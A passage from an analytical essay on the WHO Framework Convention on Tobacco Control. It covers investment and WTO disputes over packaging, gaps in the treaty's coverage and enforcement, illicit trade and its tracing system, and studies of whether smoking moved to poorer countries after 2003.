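Uruguay banned words like "light" and "mild" on cigarette packs in 2005, but officials believed companies were using pack colours to give the same impression, so in August 2008 the health ministry ordered each brand to be sold in a single version. Philip Morris's local subsidiary kept Marlboro Red and withdrew Marlboro Gold, Blue and Green. In June 2009 a presidential decree increased health warnings from 50% to 80% of the front and back of the pack. The company argued that the two rules destroyed the value of its trademarks, in breach of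 a 1988 investment treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. According to ICSID's *Award* (2016), the ruling of a tribunal at the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, the company wanted Uruguay to withdraw the rules or pay at least US$22.3 million plus interest.

The two sides disagreed about where the rules had come from. Philip Morris said a single official had thought up the one-version rule after seeing shoppers ask for "light" cigarettes and receive Marlboro Gold. Uruguay said its advisory commission had been looking for ways to carry out Article 11 of the tobacco treaty, and had considered plain packaging but decided the country was not ready for it. WHO and the treaty's secretariat filed a written submission in the case.

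The tribunal dismissed every claim in July 2016. It held that Uruguay did not need to carry out its own studies, because the treaty and its guidelines already supplied the evidence. This holding may be especially useful to small states, since few health ministries could afford to prove from scratch that a particular warning works.

Gary Born, the arbitrator appointed by Philip Morris, dissented on the one-version rule. He objected that the tobacco treaty neither required nor contemplated such a rule, and considered it arbitrary and disproportionate (IISD, *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*, 2018). His dissent suggests that a government is safest when it copies the treaty's text and more exposed when it goes further, as Article 2.1 encourages, although the majority upheld the new rule in this case.

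### Australia and plain packaging

Australia went further still with a 2011 law. Since December 2012, all tobacco packs sold there have had to be the same drab colour, with the brand name in a standard typeface and no logos. One of the law's stated aims is to carry out Australia's obligations under the tobacco treaty, whose guidelines recommend plain packaging. The industry and its allies challenged the law in three places, including Australia's High Court, where the four main companies lost in 2012.

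Philip Morris also brought an investment claim, which required it to be a foreign investor from a country with a suitable treaty. It moved ownership of its Australian business to Hong Kong, which had signed an investment treaty with Australia in 1993, and sued through Philip Morris Asia. This relocation was unusual because the company moved only its legal ownership, and did so to attack a law in the country where it was still selling cigarettes. In December 2015 the tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights, finding that Philip Morris had restructured when it could already foresee the dispute. The tribunal therefore never ruled on plain packaging, and the tobacco treaty did not decide the outcome.

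The third challenge went to the WTO, where only governments can sue. Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Honduras, Indonesia and Ukraine brought cases, and Ukraine later dropped out. Australia won before a panel in June 2018 and again on appeal in June 2020. *The Australia* (2021), the McCabe Centre's guide to the rulings, explains how the judges used the treaty. The centre specialises in cancer law and supports the treaty.

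WTO rules presume that a product regulation is lawful if it follows an "international standard". Australia wanted the tobacco guidelines to count as one, but the panel decided that they did not, because they leave each country free to carry them out in its own way. The flexibility that made the treaty easy to join therefore weakened it as a legal defence. The panel still accepted the treaty and its guidelines as evidence for its findings that smoking is a grave health risk, that packaging is a form of advertising, and that plain packs are less attractive. It also cited them when it ruled that Australia was justified in restricting trademarks. Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed against this last use of the treaty and lost. The appeal judges wrote that Australia's health reasons were "further underscored" by its commitments under a treaty that 180 countries had ratified (quoted in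 Tobacco Control Laws, *Australia*, 2020).

Burci's claim that the treaty was "decisive" in these lawsuits seems too strong for the Australian cases. The McCabe Centre itself points out that non-binding advice from WHO could have served as evidence in much the same way. Australia's law also treated foreign and domestic brands alike, unlike the Thai import ban at issue in a 1990 case. The panel in that case had accepted advertising bans without a tobacco treaty to rely on. Australia might well have won without the treaty. The treaty probably mattered more for Uruguay, which had fewer experts and less research of its own.

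### What winning cost

The Uruguay tribunal ordered Philip Morris to pay the full costs of the arbitration and part of Uruguay's legal expenses (US$7 million). Sydney Business Insights, in an article opposing investment tribunals, says Uruguay could defend itself only because Bloomberg's foundation paid its lawyers. The tobacco treaty has no fund for legal defence.

Australia spent almost A$24 million on outside lawyers and arbitration fees in the Philip Morris Asia case and recovered about half. *The conclusion of the Phillip Morris v Australia saga*, a blog post by the law firm Linklaters, explains that the tribunal left Australia with part of the bill because one of its arguments on jurisdiction had failed. A rich country can absorb a loss of about A$12 million on a case it won, but that could exceed a small country's entire tobacco control budget.

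A company can therefore benefit from a lawsuit it expects to lose, if other governments wait for the result before acting. Sydney Business Insights says that the Australian case scared other countries away from plain packaging, though it names none. New Zealand is a likely example. Its government said it wanted to see how Australia's cases turned out, and the plain packaging bill it introduced in 2014 did not pass until 2016. Britain, France, Ireland and Norway went ahead before the WTO panel had ruled, and their laws survived challenges too. All five are wealthy countries. It is harder to find out how many poorer countries dropped a proposal after a letter from a company's lawyers, because there is little record of laws that were never introduced.

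The final WTO ruling came ten years after Australia announced its plan. By 2025, 25 countries had adopted plain packaging, and the McCabe Centre thinks another WTO challenge is unlikely. Governments have less certainty about investment claims, because tribunals do not have to follow one another's decisions. The tribunal in the Philip Morris Asia case decided it on jurisdiction, so it did not rule on whether plain packaging breaches an investment treaty.

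## The case that the treaty left ways open: non-members, weak enforcement, state monopolies and smuggling

Court victories protect tobacco laws only where governments have passed them. Critics of the treaty argue that a cigarette company under pressure in one country can still shift its business to others, because some states never joined, many that joined have done little, and some governments own the cigarette maker they are supposed to regulate. Companies can also sell nicotine in products that the drafters did not foresee, and smugglers can undercut tobacco taxes even when nobody challenges those taxes in court.

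### Countries outside the treaty

Thirteen of the 193 UN member states have not joined the WHO tobacco treaty. According to the UN's treaty record, Argentina, Cuba, Haiti, Morocco, Switzerland and the United States signed but never ratified it, while the Dominican Republic, Eritrea, Indonesia, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Somalia and South Sudan did not sign. Malawi was the last country to join, in August 2023. The European Commission's web page *Overview of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, updated in September 2026, still lists 183 Parties.

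The United States and Switzerland matter mainly because tobacco companies are based there. Philip Morris International has its head office in Connecticut but sells its cigarettes only outside the United States. A separate company, Altria, owns the Marlboro brand within the country. Critics argue that the United States hosts a major cigarette company but has no treaty obligations to the countries where that company sells.

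US ratification would change less than this suggests. The US government would have to stop tobacco advertising from leaving its territory, as far as the Constitution allows, but Philip Morris could go on selling in Manila or Cairo as before. Other countries probably lose more from the absence of American money and expertise. Some supporters of the treaty may be relieved that the United States, which pressed for weaker terms, has no vote at the COP.

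Switzerland, which has not joined the treaty, hosts Philip Morris's operations centre in Lausanne and Japan Tobacco's international arm in Geneva. For years its advertising rules were too loose to meet the treaty's Article 13. In February 2022 Swiss voters approved a ban on tobacco advertising that reaches children, which removed part of the obstacle to joining. Joining would not affect the Swiss investment treaty that Philip Morris used against Uruguay.

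Indonesia is a stronger example for the critics because its market is huge. In March 2005, a few weeks after the tobacco treaty came into force, Philip Morris agreed to buy control of Sampoerna, one of the country's largest cigarette makers. The treaty had changed few laws anywhere by then, and Indonesia's smokers would have attracted the company anyway, so the timing is only weak evidence of relocation to a non-member. In 2010 Philip Morris also merged its Philippine business with the leading local manufacturer, although the Philippines had been a Party for five years.

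Defenders of the treaty can point out that its ideas have reached Indonesia, which has not ratified it. The health ministry is drafting rules that would require uniform packs for cigarettes and e-cigarettes and give companies up to 12 months to comply, according to Xinhua's *Indonesia plans standardized cigarette packaging to curb youth smoking* (2026). Indonesia already requires picture warnings, and its neighbours Singapore and Thailand have plain packaging.

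A draft can still fail, though. Juwita (2026), in *Tobacco industry opposes new sweeping controls, belated clarity*, reported in July that cigarette makers were fighting the wider set of rules days before the government's deadline for issuing them. Those rules could also cover tar, nicotine and additives. The companies complained of two years without clarity. If ministers give way, Indonesian campaigners will have no treaty commitment to hold them to.

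### Members that do little

A company looking for a lenient market can often find one among the Parties. Only 129 of the 183 had submitted their 2025 reports when the secretariat published its summary that July. China, Bangladesh, Pakistan and the Philippines, all large cigarette markets, were not among them.

*Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (2025), the WHO FCTC Secretariat's summary, shows especially weak results where the treaty deals with the industry itself rather than its customers. Article 17 asks Parties to promote other livelihoods for tobacco farmers, but of the 57% of reporting Parties that grow tobacco, only 12% have any programme for this. (The 2023 figure was just under a third, but the secretariat has since changed its questionnaire.) Brazil declared when it joined that the treaty did not restrict its support for tobacco farmers. Thirteen Parties reported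 taking civil or criminal liability action against the industry, and 44% had measures under Article 5.3 to limit unnecessary contact between officials and tobacco companies.

The treaty's qualifiers have also had practical effects. Twenty-six Parties said their constitutions prevented a comprehensive advertising ban. Of these, 21 instead restrict every form of advertising, promotion and sponsorship, and the other five did not report restricting every form.

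Parties' reports make their smoke-free laws look much more complete than they are. The WHO FCTC Secretariat's *2023 Global Progress Report on Implementation of the WHO Framework Convention* (2023) found that 95% of Parties said they banned smoking in all the public places the treaty lists. When the secretariat checked how complete the bans were, fewer than half of all Parties provided the universal protection described in the guidelines. Smoking rooms and other exceptions account for this kind of gap, and they are easy to miss in a questionnaire that asks whether a ban exists.

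Hagen, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Report Reveals that Tobacco Control Treaty Progress is Slipping*, summarise a review by campaign groups that found a growing divide between rich and poor countries. They blame a shortage of funding, infrastructure and political support in poorer countries. Governments gave similar reasons in the 2025 reports, where 88 Parties named a lack of staff as a barrier, 87 a lack of money and 66 interference by the tobacco industry and its allies.

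The COP's decision on funding is puzzling given those counts. *Mobilization by Parties of sustainable resources for tobacco control* (WHO FCTC Conference of the Parties, 2025) cites the same paragraph of the secretariat's report but ranks industry interference above lack of money, which it calls a "secondary barrier". The reason may be that half of the 66 Parties that reported interference called it their main obstacle. The ranking also suits rich Parties, because it weakens the case for spending their aid budgets on tobacco control.

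The decision leaves poorer members to rely largely on their own resources. It calls domestic funding the "core strategy", says the treaty's aid programme and investment fund cannot sustain national work, and urges Parties only "to consider voluntarily scaling up" their international support. Tobacco control received 0.3% of all development aid for health between 2018 and 2021, according to the NCD Alliance's *Eleventh session of the Conference of the Parties (COP11)* (2025). GATC, a coalition of campaign groups, puts the worldwide funding shortfall at about US$27.4 billion in *Options for sustainable funding mechanisms for FCTC implementation* (2025), based partly on its own analysis. The COP has asked the secretariat to report on the gap at the next session.

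Malawi, one of the world's most tobacco-dependent economies, is likely to test how far this approach can go. The industry counted it as a friendly government during the negotiations, according to *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, a profile by the industry-monitoring research group Tobacco Tactics. Since joining the treaty in 2023, Malawi has filed its first report and told the secretariat that it is working on a national coordinating committee. It has until 2028 to ban tobacco advertising. Helping tens of thousands of farmers change crops would cost far more than a committee, and no other Party has to help pay for it.

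The best reply from the treaty's defenders is that a poor government can fund tobacco control by taxing tobacco. Tauras summarises investment cases for 21 low- and middle-income countries, and in every one the benefits of the main measures exceeded their cost. Tobacco use cost the low-income countries among them an average of US$95 million a year, or 1.1% of national output. Tax had the highest return of any measure. After a 30% price rise, the poorest fifth of smokers would pay an average of only 12% of the extra spending, because they would cut back most.

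Few finance ministries are acting on the investment cases, even though the sums appear favourable. Only 40 countries tax cigarettes at 75% of the price or more, according to Devex's *Low-income countries are missing out on tobacco tax gains amid aid cuts*. The investment cases compare costs and benefits for a whole country over many years, but a minister deciding on this year's budget may care more about an angry manufacturer or tobacco farmers in a marginal district.

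### Governments that sell cigarettes

China ratified the treaty in October 2005. The state also owns China National Tobacco Corporation, which has a near-total monopoly on cigarettes there and accounts for 46% of world sales, according to GSTHR's *Tobacco harm reduction and the FCTC*. GSTHR is an advocacy project that wants smokers to switch to less harmful nicotine products, and it often criticises the treaty's institutions.

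The corporation and the government's tobacco regulator are in practice a single organisation with two names. The ministry above them also led the treaty's implementation until 2018, when the national health authority took over. The treasury also depends on the monopoly's taxes and profits. Health officials who propose stronger measures must therefore persuade colleagues in government whose job is to sell cigarettes.

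The treaty's rules on pack warnings accommodate this arrangement. Chinese packs carry text warnings without pictures, which Article 11 allows. China can therefore meet the mandatory minimum while its monopoly still prints famous landmarks and gold lettering on packs that people buy as gifts.

The treaty's text does not exempt state companies. Its definition of the industry covers manufacturers, wholesalers and importers, whoever owns them. Tobacco Tactics explains that the guidelines on Article 5.3 recommend treating a state-owned company like any other. But these are only guidelines, and the Czech Republic declared when it joined that it does not consider them a source of legal obligations. The COP also cannot make a sovereign government separate its regulator from its manufacturer.

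China's state tobacco monopoly is a serious obstacle to reducing smoking, but it largely helps the treaty limit industry relocation, because it sells mostly at home and keeps foreign companies out of the world's largest market. Opening China to Philip Morris and British American Tobacco would probably repeat South Korea's rise in smoking among boys on a much larger scale. A monopoly with no competitors can even help a government that wants less smoking, because the government can raise prices or cut supply without opposition from private shareholders. Thailand's monopoly was still making cigarettes when the country passed its strict tobacco laws in 1992.

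Japan's position is harder to defend. Japan accepted the treaty in 2004, but its law requires the government to hold at least a third of Japan Tobacco, which has bought foreign rivals and sells around the world. The finance ministry therefore earns dividends when the company sells more cigarettes in other Parties' territory, and the treaty does not prevent this.

### E-cigarettes, heated tobacco and pouches

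The treaty applies to "tobacco products", which it defines as products made at least partly from tobacco leaf for smoking, sucking, chewing or snuffing. Heated tobacco sticks meet this definition because they contain processed leaf, which a device warms without burning. People still argue over whether their vapour counts as tobacco smoke under Article 8. E-cigarettes, which heat a liquid, and nicotine pouches, which sit under the lip, usually contain no leaf, though they may contain nicotine from a tobacco plant or a laboratory.

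Campaigners who want the treaty to cover all of the new products point to Article 5.2, which requires Parties to adopt measures to prevent and reduce "nicotine addiction" as well as tobacco use. Advocates of the products cite Article 1, which includes "harm reduction strategies" in its definition of tobacco control, and argue that governments should help smokers switch. Both sides have support in the text, but neither phrase specifies what a law on e-cigarettes should contain, as Article 11 does for the size of a cigarette warning.

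Companies already sell newer nicotine products in many of the treaty's member countries. Among Parties that reported in 2025, 91 said nicotine e-cigarettes were legally on sale, 89 said the same of heated tobacco and 70 of nicotine pouches. Only 40 reported testing or measuring what e-cigarettes contain. The World Patients Alliance's *New WHO Report Extends Tobacco Control Protection to 6.1 Billion People* (2025) cites WHO's count of 133 countries that regulate or ban e-cigarettes and more than 60 that have no rules for them. In countries without such rules, a company that cannot advertise cigarettes may still be free to advertise e-cigarettes.

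Some governments have deliberately cut taxes on the new products. New Zealand, one of the strictest countries on cigarettes, halved its excise on heated tobacco, and Sweden cut its tax on snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip, by 20%. The secretariat warns that such cuts could undermine public health. Whether they do depends on who uses the products. Harm falls sharply if a smoker of 40 cigarettes a day switches to snus, but rises if a teenager who would never have smoked takes up nicotine pouches. So if cigarette sales fall while pouch sales rise, the treaty could be working or the industry could have found a way around it.

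Defenders can also point to countries closing the gap themselves. Peru's new advertising ban covers tobacco and its substitutes, though it covers e-cigarettes only partly, and the EU ended some labelling exemptions for heated tobacco in 2022. But without a shared minimum standard, companies can still choose among very different national rules, much as they did with cigarettes in the 1980s.

### The companies' part in smuggling

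In the 1990s some tobacco manufacturers supplied smugglers, though manufacturers describe smuggling as a crime against them. Canadian companies exported huge numbers of cigarettes to the United States, where few people smoked Canadian brands. These exports carried no Canadian tax, and smugglers brought many of them back to sell below the legal price. The industry blamed high taxes for the smuggling, and in February 1994 the federal government and several provinces cut them.

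Much later, in 2008, Imperial Tobacco Canada and Rothmans, Benson & Hedges pleaded guilty to helping others sell or possess cigarettes without the required tax stamps. Together they agreed to pay more than C$1 billion in fines and settlements. Two more companies pleaded guilty in 2010.

While governments were negotiating the treaty's smuggling terms, Philip Morris argued that they would do better to work with the industry than to adopt the draft treaty's measures. It made this argument in a 2000 submission to two US departments, cited by Tobacco Tactics. The company's consultants had told it that future protocols would affect it more than the main treaty would.

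### Tracing a pack

The Parties responded by adopting the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products in 2012, and it came into force in 2018. The Protocol is supposed to let authorities identify who diverted a pack, which they cannot do from the marks required by Article 15.

A manufacturer needs a licence before it makes any cigarettes, and it must check that its customers are genuine and are not ordering far more than their market could smoke. Each pack receives a unique code that is hard to remove. The code links to a record of where and when the pack was made, its intended market and its first buyer. Companies that handle the pack later add further buyers and shipments to the record as far as they can. An inspector who seizes the pack can look up the code and find the last recorded owner. If the pack came from another country, the inspector requests the record from that country's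 authorities through a central contact point at the treaty's secretariat. Governments may not delegate their duties in this system to the tobacco industry.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so a missing licence, code or reply can end the search. The WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade* (2025), which had reports from 46 of the Protocol's 69 Parties, shows how many of these are missing.

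| Stage | Measure | Share of reporting Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Licence to make cigarettes | 80% |
| First sale | Duty to check customers | 44% |
| Packing | Markings on cigarette packs | 70% |
| Export | Markings on packs intended for export | About 39% |
| Later sales | Duty to keep full records of transactions | 74% |
| Seizure | Enforcement information shared with other countries | 41% |
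| Recovery of tax | Power to charge companies for lost tax on seized goods | 59% |
| Prosecution | Legal assistance given to another country | 22% |

The export figure is the most worrying because Canada's problem began with exported cigarettes, and most reporting Parties do not say that they mark such packs. Half of the reporting Parties with a free-trade zone allow companies to make or trade tobacco there. Some of the lower figures may mean that no case arose, since a country that received no request for legal help could not have given any.

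Only Parties to the main treaty can join the Protocol, which rules out the United States and Indonesia, and China has signed but not ratified it. Some countries that matter greatly to smugglers have joined, including Paraguay, long a source of contraband cigarettes for Brazil, in 2022 and Poland in 2023. Nigeria reported that an investigation of British American Tobacco's local business found illicit trade, unlawful competition and obstruction of justice. Its competition regulator fined the company and its affiliates US$110 million for a range of offences. This suggests that a poorer country can penalise a large manufacturer, though the regulator relied on Nigerian competition law and could have done so without the Protocol.

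### What the EU's auditors found

The European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (September 2026) found fragmented national efforts that no single body coordinates. The EU should be one of the easier places to make the system work, because its members share a customs union and a tracking system for packs, and they can pay for scanners and investigators. The EU itself and 19 of its 27 member states have joined the Protocol.

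The auditors examined 40 seizures in Belgium, Spain, Poland and Romania and found cooperation with another member state in only 14. Some EU countries treat smuggling only as a crime, while others handle smaller cases as administrative offences. In some places, a person who runs an illegal factory faces a shorter prison sentence than one who smuggles. Romania's customs authority warned that such differences could encourage criminals to relocate to countries with lighter penalties, which is the kind of relocation a common standard is supposed to prevent.

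Changes in the illegal trade have also weakened the Protocol's main tool. Criminal groups have moved production from Ukraine into the EU, and police have found illegal factories in almost every member state. According to *EU Is Failing To Stem Illegal Tobacco Trade And Rising Health Risks* (Sassmannshausen, 2026), factories inside the EU are closer to well-paying customers and avoid checks at its outer border. One in Spain had about 3 million counterfeit packs, worth €15 million. A factory typically lasts two to four months, and its owners can recover their setup costs within weeks.

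Tracking codes cannot identify the owner of a factory that was never in the tracking system. Investigators have to trace the factory's machines and raw tobacco instead, but EU product rules do not require anyone to track either. In 2025 the European Commission proposed better monitoring of raw tobacco as part of a new tobacco tax law, but the proposal does not cover machines, and member states had not adopted it by May 2026.

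Defenders of the treaty can point to the auditors' observation that genuine branded cigarettes make up a falling share of seizures relative to counterfeits. Tracking, along with legal agreements that the EU reached with British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco in 2010, could explain this trend by making it harder for manufacturers' own products to reach the black market. But the growth of counterfeiting would produce the same trend by itself, and the auditors found that nobody had properly assessed the agreements.

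The auditors were more critical of the separate, voluntary agreements that about half of the member states have with tobacco companies. These are mostly secret, and even the customs authorities in the four countries did not know what theirs contained. Officials valued the companies' help in recognising fake packs and machinery. However, a manufacturer has more reason to help with counterfeits, which reduce its sales, than with genuine cigarettes it has already sold to a careless wholesaler. The auditors warned that enforcement could shift towards the industry's priorities.

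### Do high taxes cause smuggling?

Tobacco companies have used smuggling as an argument against taxes since at least the Canadian case, and their allies still do. TAE, a European taxpayers' lobby, says tax rises have left the black market booming and puts lost revenue at €19.4 billion in 2024. A study by the consultancy KPMG found that illicit cigarettes made up 10.3% of EU consumption in 2025, or 41.8 billion cigarettes, the highest level in more than a decade (EU Reporter, 2026). A tobacco manufacturer commissions the study every year, and the EU's auditors advise caution in using it, but neither the Commission nor most member states have an independent estimate.

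Part of the industry's argument is correct. A higher tax widens the gap between the legal price and the smuggler's costs, and the auditors accept in their report that differences in excise duty cause cigarettes to move across borders. Petri Sarvamaa, who led the audit, said "it stands to reason" that taxation could channel trade towards illicit markets, according to Eunews.

But the illicit share of sales can rise even when a tax reduces smoking. Suppose people in a country smoke 100 packs, 9 of them illicit, and a tax rise cuts legal sales from 91 packs to 80. The illicit share goes up from 9% to about 10% with no increase in smuggling. If smuggling also grows, from 9 packs to 12, the share reaches 13%, but total smoking has fallen from 100 packs to 92. In the terms used for relocation, legal sales fell by 11 and illicit sales rose by 3, so leakage is about 27%. The industry's argument would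 count against the tax on health grounds only if leakage were close to 100%.

Smuggling also depends on supply and on the risk of getting caught. Canada's taxes made smuggling profitable in the early 1990s, but the smugglers also needed enormous quantities of Canadian brands, which the manufacturers sold them. After 2000, Britain kept some of Europe's highest tobacco taxes but spent more on customs officers, scanners and prosecutions. Its tax authority estimates that the illicit share of cigarettes fell from around a fifth to roughly a tenth within about a decade.

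A government with weak customs and a neighbour that sells cigarettes at a third of the price has more reason to worry. A large tax rise there could lose much of its effect, at least until enforcement improves or the neighbour raises its own taxes. The European Commission has started a study of how much of the EU's tobacco tax gap is due to illicit trade.

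## Whether smoking shifted to poorer countries after 2003

Smuggling weakens a tobacco tax in the country that raised it, but the treaty's supporters were more afraid that companies would shift their efforts to poorer countries, and that smoking would grow there while it declined in rich ones. Two large studies of what happened after 2003 disagree. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, a 2019 study led by Steven Hoffman of York University in Toronto, found that adults in poorer countries smoked more than expected after their governments adopted the treaty. Paraje and colleagues found that young people smoked less than expected after their countries ratified it, especially in the poorest countries.

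Cigarette consumption per adult has fallen worldwide since about 1985, but the number of smokers rose from 720 million in 1980 to almost a billion in 2012 because population growth outweighed the fall in the smoking rate. According to WHO's trend report of October 2025, which counts users of every kind of tobacco, the total fell from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024. The largest improvement was among men in South-East Asia, and Europe now has the highest rate of tobacco use of any region. That doesn't look like a mass movement of smoking to poor countries, but WHO's figures come partly from models and don't show how many cigarettes each user smokes.

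### Cigarette sales in 71 countries

Hoffman, Mammone and colleagues had to assemble their own data, as they describe in *Cigarette consumption estimates for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015* (2019). Fourteen research assistants searched for production, trade and sales figures for 214 countries, and volunteers went through printed books for places such as Cuba and Iran. The team found usable figures for 71 countries, where 85% of the world's people live and over 95% of its cigarettes are smoked. They also calculated production plus imports minus exports, to check sales figures or substitute for them. The data leave out smuggled cigarettes and most other forms of tobacco. India's figure of 117 cigarettes per adult a year is so low partly because many Indians smoke bidis, cheap hand-rolled sticks that the data don't include.

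To judge the treaty, the researchers also used two methods to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it.

Interrupted time series analysis fits a line to the years before an event, extends it past the event, and checks whether the actual figures depart from it. The study applied this method to the yearly change in cigarettes smoked per adult. For low- and middle-income countries, the fitted line shows consumption growing by about 33 cigarettes a year in the early 1970s. That growth shrinks by 1.6 cigarettes each year and becomes a decline around 1990. Extended to 2013, the line shows consumption falling by about 35 cigarettes a year. If the actual yearly changes after 2003 were consistently above the line, people were smoking more than the old trend predicted.

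The other method was a forecast. The researchers used data from before the treaty to estimate how each country's smoking had varied with its economy, political system, tobacco industry and human development. They then put later values into the same equation and compared its predictions with actual consumption.

| Countries | Time series: shift in the yearly change after 2003 (95% interval) | Forecast: consumption per adult by 2013 |
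|---|---|---|
| World | +24 cigarettes (−1 to +49) | No clear difference |
| High-income | −23 (−67 to +22) | Over 1,000 below forecast |
| Low- and middle-income | +32 (+2 to +62) | Over 500 above forecast |

Neither method showed that the worldwide decline had sped up. The time series estimate suggests that it slowed slightly, though the interval just includes zero. In 2008, the average adult smoked 150 more cigarettes than the forecast model predicted, but the difference would have had to reach 364 to fall outside the model's 95% range. Moving the starting point to 1999, when negotiations were getting under way, didn't change the conclusion, and neither did using the year the treaty became binding on each country.

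The contrast between rich and poor countries drew more attention than the world result. York University's press release, *Global tobacco control treaty is leaving some countries vulnerable* (2019), put it in the headline. But while both methods show a rise in poorer countries relative to the counterfactual, only the forecast shows a clear fall in rich ones. The time series estimates for rich countries add up to about 210 fewer cigarettes per adult over the ten years to 2013, a fifth of the forecast figure, with an interval that includes no effect. Global Strategy Lab, the research group that Hoffman founded, now describes the result in terms closer to the time series. Its *Where to next?* (2025) describes consumption in high-income countries as continuing "its historical downward trends".

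Another reason to doubt the larger figure is that it may rest on too high a forecast. Nine of the world's 20 biggest cigarette markets in 2010 were high-income countries, and their adults smoked about 1,450 cigarettes each that year. If rich countries were 1,000 below forecast by 2013, the forecast must have been well over 2,000 each, even though smoking there had been declining for decades. The equation assumes that wealth and the other variables affected smoking the same way before and after 2003. If people in rich countries had stopped spending extra income on cigarettes, it would predict too much smoking there and overstate the later fall.

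The forecast has a more specific weakness in Europe. Russian consumption more than doubled between 1996 and 2002, then levelled off. *Tobacco control* (Bauld, 2019), an editorial that the *BMJ* published alongside the study, links the doubling to the years after the Soviet collapse. A forecast based on those years could easily predict continued growth. Ten countries also joined the EU in May 2004 and had to adopt its tobacco rules, so some of Europe's improvement would probably have happened without the treaty.

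### Young smokers in 170 countries

Paraje and colleagues counted smokers instead of cigarettes. They focused on people aged 10 to 24, because most lifelong smokers start by 25 and young people respond most to higher prices. For adults aged 45 to 59, they measured quitting as the share of people who had ever smoked and had since stopped. For each country, they compared the ten years before it ratified the treaty with the ten years after.

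This was also an interrupted time series analysis, but it allowed for a curve in the earlier trend. The researchers tried five straight and curved models, chose the one that best fitted the years before ratification, and extended it for a decade. Across 170 countries, excluding China, they found 24.0 million fewer smokers under 25 than expected from the earlier trend, a reduction of 15.5%. The interval runs from 0.4 million to 47.6 million, so the effect could have been very large or close to nothing. They also estimated 2.0 million additional quitters among the middle-aged.

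| Countries | Smoking under age 25, before ratification | Year of ratification | After ratification | Estimated difference from the old trend after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World without China | 13.3% | 12.5% | 11.2% | −7.5% |
| High-income | 24.9% | 23.1% | 20.6% | +11.5% |
| Upper-middle-income | 19.2% | 18.0% | 15.9% | −11.0% |
| Lower-middle-income | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.4% | −6.8% |
| Low-income | 8.7% | 8.6% | 8.2% | −36.8% |
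| China | 10.8% | 10.7% | 13.1% | Not in the group estimates |

The last column reverses Hoffman's pattern. Relative to trend, youth smoking fell by far the most in low-income countries. It also kept falling in rich countries, but by less than their old trend predicted. If companies had moved their efforts to the poorest countries and succeeded in recruiting teenagers there, the result should have been the opposite.

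However, the low-income estimate seems too large. Youth smoking in those countries barely changed before ratification and fell by less than half a percentage point afterwards. For a rate of 8.2% to be more than a third below the old trend, the trend must have been heading for about 12 or 13%. The earlier averages show no sign of such a rise. The projected rise comes from extending a curve that fits ten years of data closely but can swing sharply over the next ten. The same problem affects the estimate for rich countries, where youth smoking fell by 1.8 points before ratification and 2.5 points after it, yet the curve implies that progress slowed.

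The plain percentages support the more modest conclusion that youth smoking declined after ratification in every income group, and by more than it had before. Apart from China, there is no sign that it moved from rich countries to poor ones.

Youth smoking fell further below trend in countries that raised tobacco tax sharply. In 23 countries the tax share of the price of the best-selling cigarettes rose by at least 10 percentage points between 2008 and 2012. Youth smoking there ended up 21.8% below trend, against 7.1% in countries with smaller increases or none. Paraje and colleagues estimate that if every country had raised tax by that much, there would have been 44 million fewer young smokers, instead of 24 million fewer. They acknowledge that this doesn't isolate the effect of tax, since a government willing to raise it sharply was probably doing other things as well.

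### Why the two studies disagree

Paraje and colleagues attribute the earlier study's result to the dates it used. Hoffman's main analysis tested for a change after 2003, when only five countries had ratified the treaty, and used a trend that began in 1970. They argue that smoking in the 1970s is of little use as a guide for a country that ratified in 2006.

The date is probably the less important of these objections, because Hoffman's study still found no effect when it used the year the treaty became binding on each country. That check compared only three years on either side, though, which is short for laws that may take years to pass. The choice of baseline matters more, because a trend that begins in 1970 includes decades of growth in poorer countries that had little to do with conditions in 2003. Starting in 1995 avoids this problem but leaves few data points, so the answer depends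 heavily on the shape of the curve.

The studies also used different kinds of data. Paraje and colleagues relied on the Global Burden of Disease project, which combines 3,625 national surveys and uses a statistical model to fill in the years and countries without one. Hoffman and colleagues had criticised an earlier dataset from the same institute because its model smoothed out sudden changes, which a study of this type needs to detect. For Russia, that dataset showed a steady, moderate rise from 1993 to 2012, while sales figures show a doubling and then a plateau. Paraje and colleagues accept that smoothing can affect the estimates, but they got similar results when they repeated the analysis with the 65 countries that had the most surveys. This supports their worldwide finding more than their low-income result, because poor countries tend to have the fewest surveys.

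Sales figures miss contraband, so they can overstate how far a tax rise in a rich country reduces smoking. A poor country that gets control of its black market will also record a rise in legal sales, even if nobody there smokes more. Both errors would exaggerate Hoffman's contrast between rich and poor countries.

The two studies disagree most about poorer countries, where their data barely overlap. Paraje and colleagues included 21 low-income countries, while Hoffman's data include only about five. Hoffman's poorer group includes China, which Paraje and colleagues left out of their totals.

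Both results could be true even if the data were perfect. Suppose fewer teenagers take up smoking in a growing economy, while their fathers earn more and go from ten cigarettes a day to fifteen. The number of young smokers falls and cigarette consumption rises. Anderson and colleagues found something similar for 2010 to 2015, when smoking among men rose by 0.1 percentage points in the least developed countries and 0.5 points in lower-middle-income ones, but fell by two points in both richer groups. Having fewer young smokers is better in the long run, but heavier smoking among middle-aged men causes illness sooner.

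Neither study casts doubt on the measures that the treaty recommends. Gravely, Giovino and colleagues (2017) compared 126 countries in *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. Each additional measure that a country brought up to the highest level between 2007 and 2014 was associated with a fall in the smoking rate of about 1.6 percentage points between 2005 and 2015. The measures may not have caused the fall, since keen governments may have had other advantages. Hoffman nonetheless agrees that the policies work and doubts only that the treaty made countries carry them out faster.

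*Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade* (Chung-Hall, Craig and colleagues, 2018), a review of the evidence, cites a finding that fits this doubt. Among 195 countries, a larger share achieved a significant decline in daily smoking between 1990 and 2005 than between 2005 and 2015. Smoking may have declined first in the countries where it was easiest to reduce, in which case the treaty would not be to blame for slower progress later. Still, a supporter of the treaty in 2003 would not have predicted this result.

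### China's part in the rise

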